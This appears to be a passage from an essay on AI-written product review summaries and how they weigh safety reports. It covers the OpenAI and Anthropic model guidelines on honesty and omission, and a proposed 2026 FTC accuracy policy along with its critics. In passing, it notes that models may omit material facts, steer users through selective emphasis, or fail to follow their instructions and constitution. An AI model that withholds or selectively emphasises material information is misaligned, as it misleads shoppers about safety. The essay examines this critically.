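
### A judge nobody appointed

Even a summarizer that only mentions reports has to decide which ones are good enough, and nobody appointed it to judge them. A court gives reasons and usually allows an appeal, but a seller whose charger gets a warning may have neither. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* makes a similar complaint that Claude, Anthropic's model, has a professional's discretion with "no license to revoke, no liability to attach". A shop is an especially awkward judge because it earns money from the sales a warning would prevent. One faulty rule could also affect millions of products, whereas a bad verdict in a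 consumer magazine affects only the products it reviewed.

OpenAI has a related worry about its own power. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Unlike the temperature of a plug, how much alarm to cause over an unconfirmed report is partly a moral question.

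Frequency weighting is also a choice, and it harms people too. Wayfair's engineers chose to keep five aspects per product, and Tripadvisor chose to favour dominant themes. A family that booked the Riu Palace because its summary called it "spotless", and then fell ill, would have been harmed partly by Tripadvisor's choice. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) notes that AI companies have to balance accuracy against succinctness, clarity and relevance, and that human values affect each of these. Summarizing 200 reviews in 300 characters requires such judgments.

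Defenders of counting can reasonably answer that counts are easier to inspect. If a summary reports that seven customers mention a smell, the seller can find the seven reviews and check them. It is hard to tell why a model judged a thermometer reading credible, and Naphade's tests suggest that asking the model may not help.

This is an advantage, but deployed systems lose much of it. Amazon doesn't publish its thresholds, and pipelines like Wayfair's rely on a model to group complaints before counting them.

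A platform could make evidence weighting easier to inspect by linking each warning to its review and publishing the checks that a report must pass. For example, it could require a physically possible reading and either a confirmed purchase or original image files. A seller could then dispute a particular check instead of a model's overall impression. The objection also applies much less to "one buyer reports a hot plug" than to "this charger overheats", because the first wording lets readers judge the charger for themselves.

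### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's guidelines support parts of both approaches. When a topic has several perspectives, the Model Spec (27 October 2025) tells models to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually go together in science because experts tend to accept well-supported claims. In a set of reviews, the most accepted claim may not be the best supported, and the instruction doesn't specify how to divide the space when that happens. The Spec also warns against false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view, but that hardly applies to a charger with an 11% chance of a fault.

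OpenAI's rules on honesty are more useful for the charger example. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It also lists selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as ways of steering a user towards an agenda. A model that read the hot plug report and left it out of an answer about whether the charger is safe would probably break the first rule. A model in a pipeline like Wayfair's might never receive the report, in which case the omission would be the fault of the pipeline's designers.

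The Spec also discourages treating a possible explanation as a conclusion. In one of its examples, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. A good answer gives the typical cause but makes clear that there are others, while "You have orthostatic hypotension" counts as a violation. Similarly, a good summary of the charger claims would report the heat and leave open whether the plug or the wall socket is at fault.

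Shops can change much of this behaviour because the rules on honesty and objectivity are defaults. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models override them with explicit instructions, subject to its usage policies. A shop could tell the model to report only the five most common themes. OpenAI is stricter where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT, where a third party's customization must not introduce omissions that undermine informed opinions. A shopper who pastes all 200 reviews into ChatGPT may therefore see a warning that is missing from the shop's own summary. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a later update to the Spec, on 18 August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when a shopper asks why everyone agrees that a charger is safe.

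Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and thoughtful, and to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well in all circumstances. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage saying that Claude's influence on society makes honesty "even more crucial". These aims favour including the attributed warning about the charger. Leaving it out would be unhelpful to a shopper who cares about safety, and stating the fault as fact would claim more than the evidence supports.

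General aims still need someone to interpret them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself helps produce training data from the constitution, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution.

Models can also apply different standards of balance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using Claude and GPT-5 to grade whether pairs of answers on political topics were even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently. Claude failed those pairs because that answer didn't engage with the request. Graders might also split on a summary that reads "opinions on the charger's safety vary", because it sounds balanced but omits both the thermometer reading and the 79 buyers who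 mention no heat.

### Should the government require accuracy?

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy that would treat some departures from accuracy as deception. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the commission argues that a company may violate Section 5 if it steers its systems' output away from what consumers reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

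The proposal followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law, which it said appears to coerce companies into advancing the state's ideological objectives. Both voting commissioners approved the request for comments.

A company could avoid liability by disclosing that its system puts other objectives ahead of what users expect, but it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

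The proposal probably wouldn't apply to a summary that omits the hot plug because only one person reported it. Counting mentions is not an ideological objective, and the commission accepts that AI systems must balance accuracy against brevity and relevance. A shop that secretly instructed its model to play down safety complaints to sell more chargers would be a closer case. The commission's main concern is ideology, but according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, it thinks steering a model away from users' reasonable expectations in general, including accuracy, is likely to be deceptive. A shop that weighs evidence could protect itself with a line such as "we give extra space to documented safety reports".

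The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the commission to withdraw the proposal. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer, because readers expect the truth. They argue that this would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts, and that it isn't the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

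They also object that the proposal takes sides, because it warns against companies that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. A future commission could use the same power against what models say about vaccines or climate science. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urge the agency to focus on protecting consumers instead.

The groups' technical argument is that developers have to make choices about a model's behaviour to make it useful at all, so there is no unaltered, purely factual version to return to. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the commission misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The three groups accept that individual facts in a model's output can be accurate or inaccurate. But they consider accuracy an incoherent standard for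 a language model's behaviour as a whole, just as it is for a search engine's algorithm.

An agency could test whether the charger's plug overheats. But the summary that omits the report contains no false sentence, so punishing the shop would require a ruling on which true sentences the summary should have included. The groups want to keep that kind of editorial decision from the government, and it would be worrying to have a commission with political priorities make it. A narrower rule against false claims would carry less risk. If a shop advertised that its summaries always include documented safety reports and they didn't, the commission could treat that as ordinary false advertising.

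The objection doesn't count against a shop that chooses to weigh evidence. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, and as the groups read it, it would protect the shop's choice.

Some of the disclosures that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest would also make that choice easier to inspect. One would require companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The groups think such a rule might survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't force a company to take a position. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts.

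A shop's prompt might read, "Mention a documented safety report even if only one buyer makes it." Sellers would then know the rule, and shoppers would know what a summary without a warning is supposed to mean. Outsiders would still have to test whether the summaries follow the rule, since models don't always follow their instructions and the pipeline may discard the report before it reaches the model.
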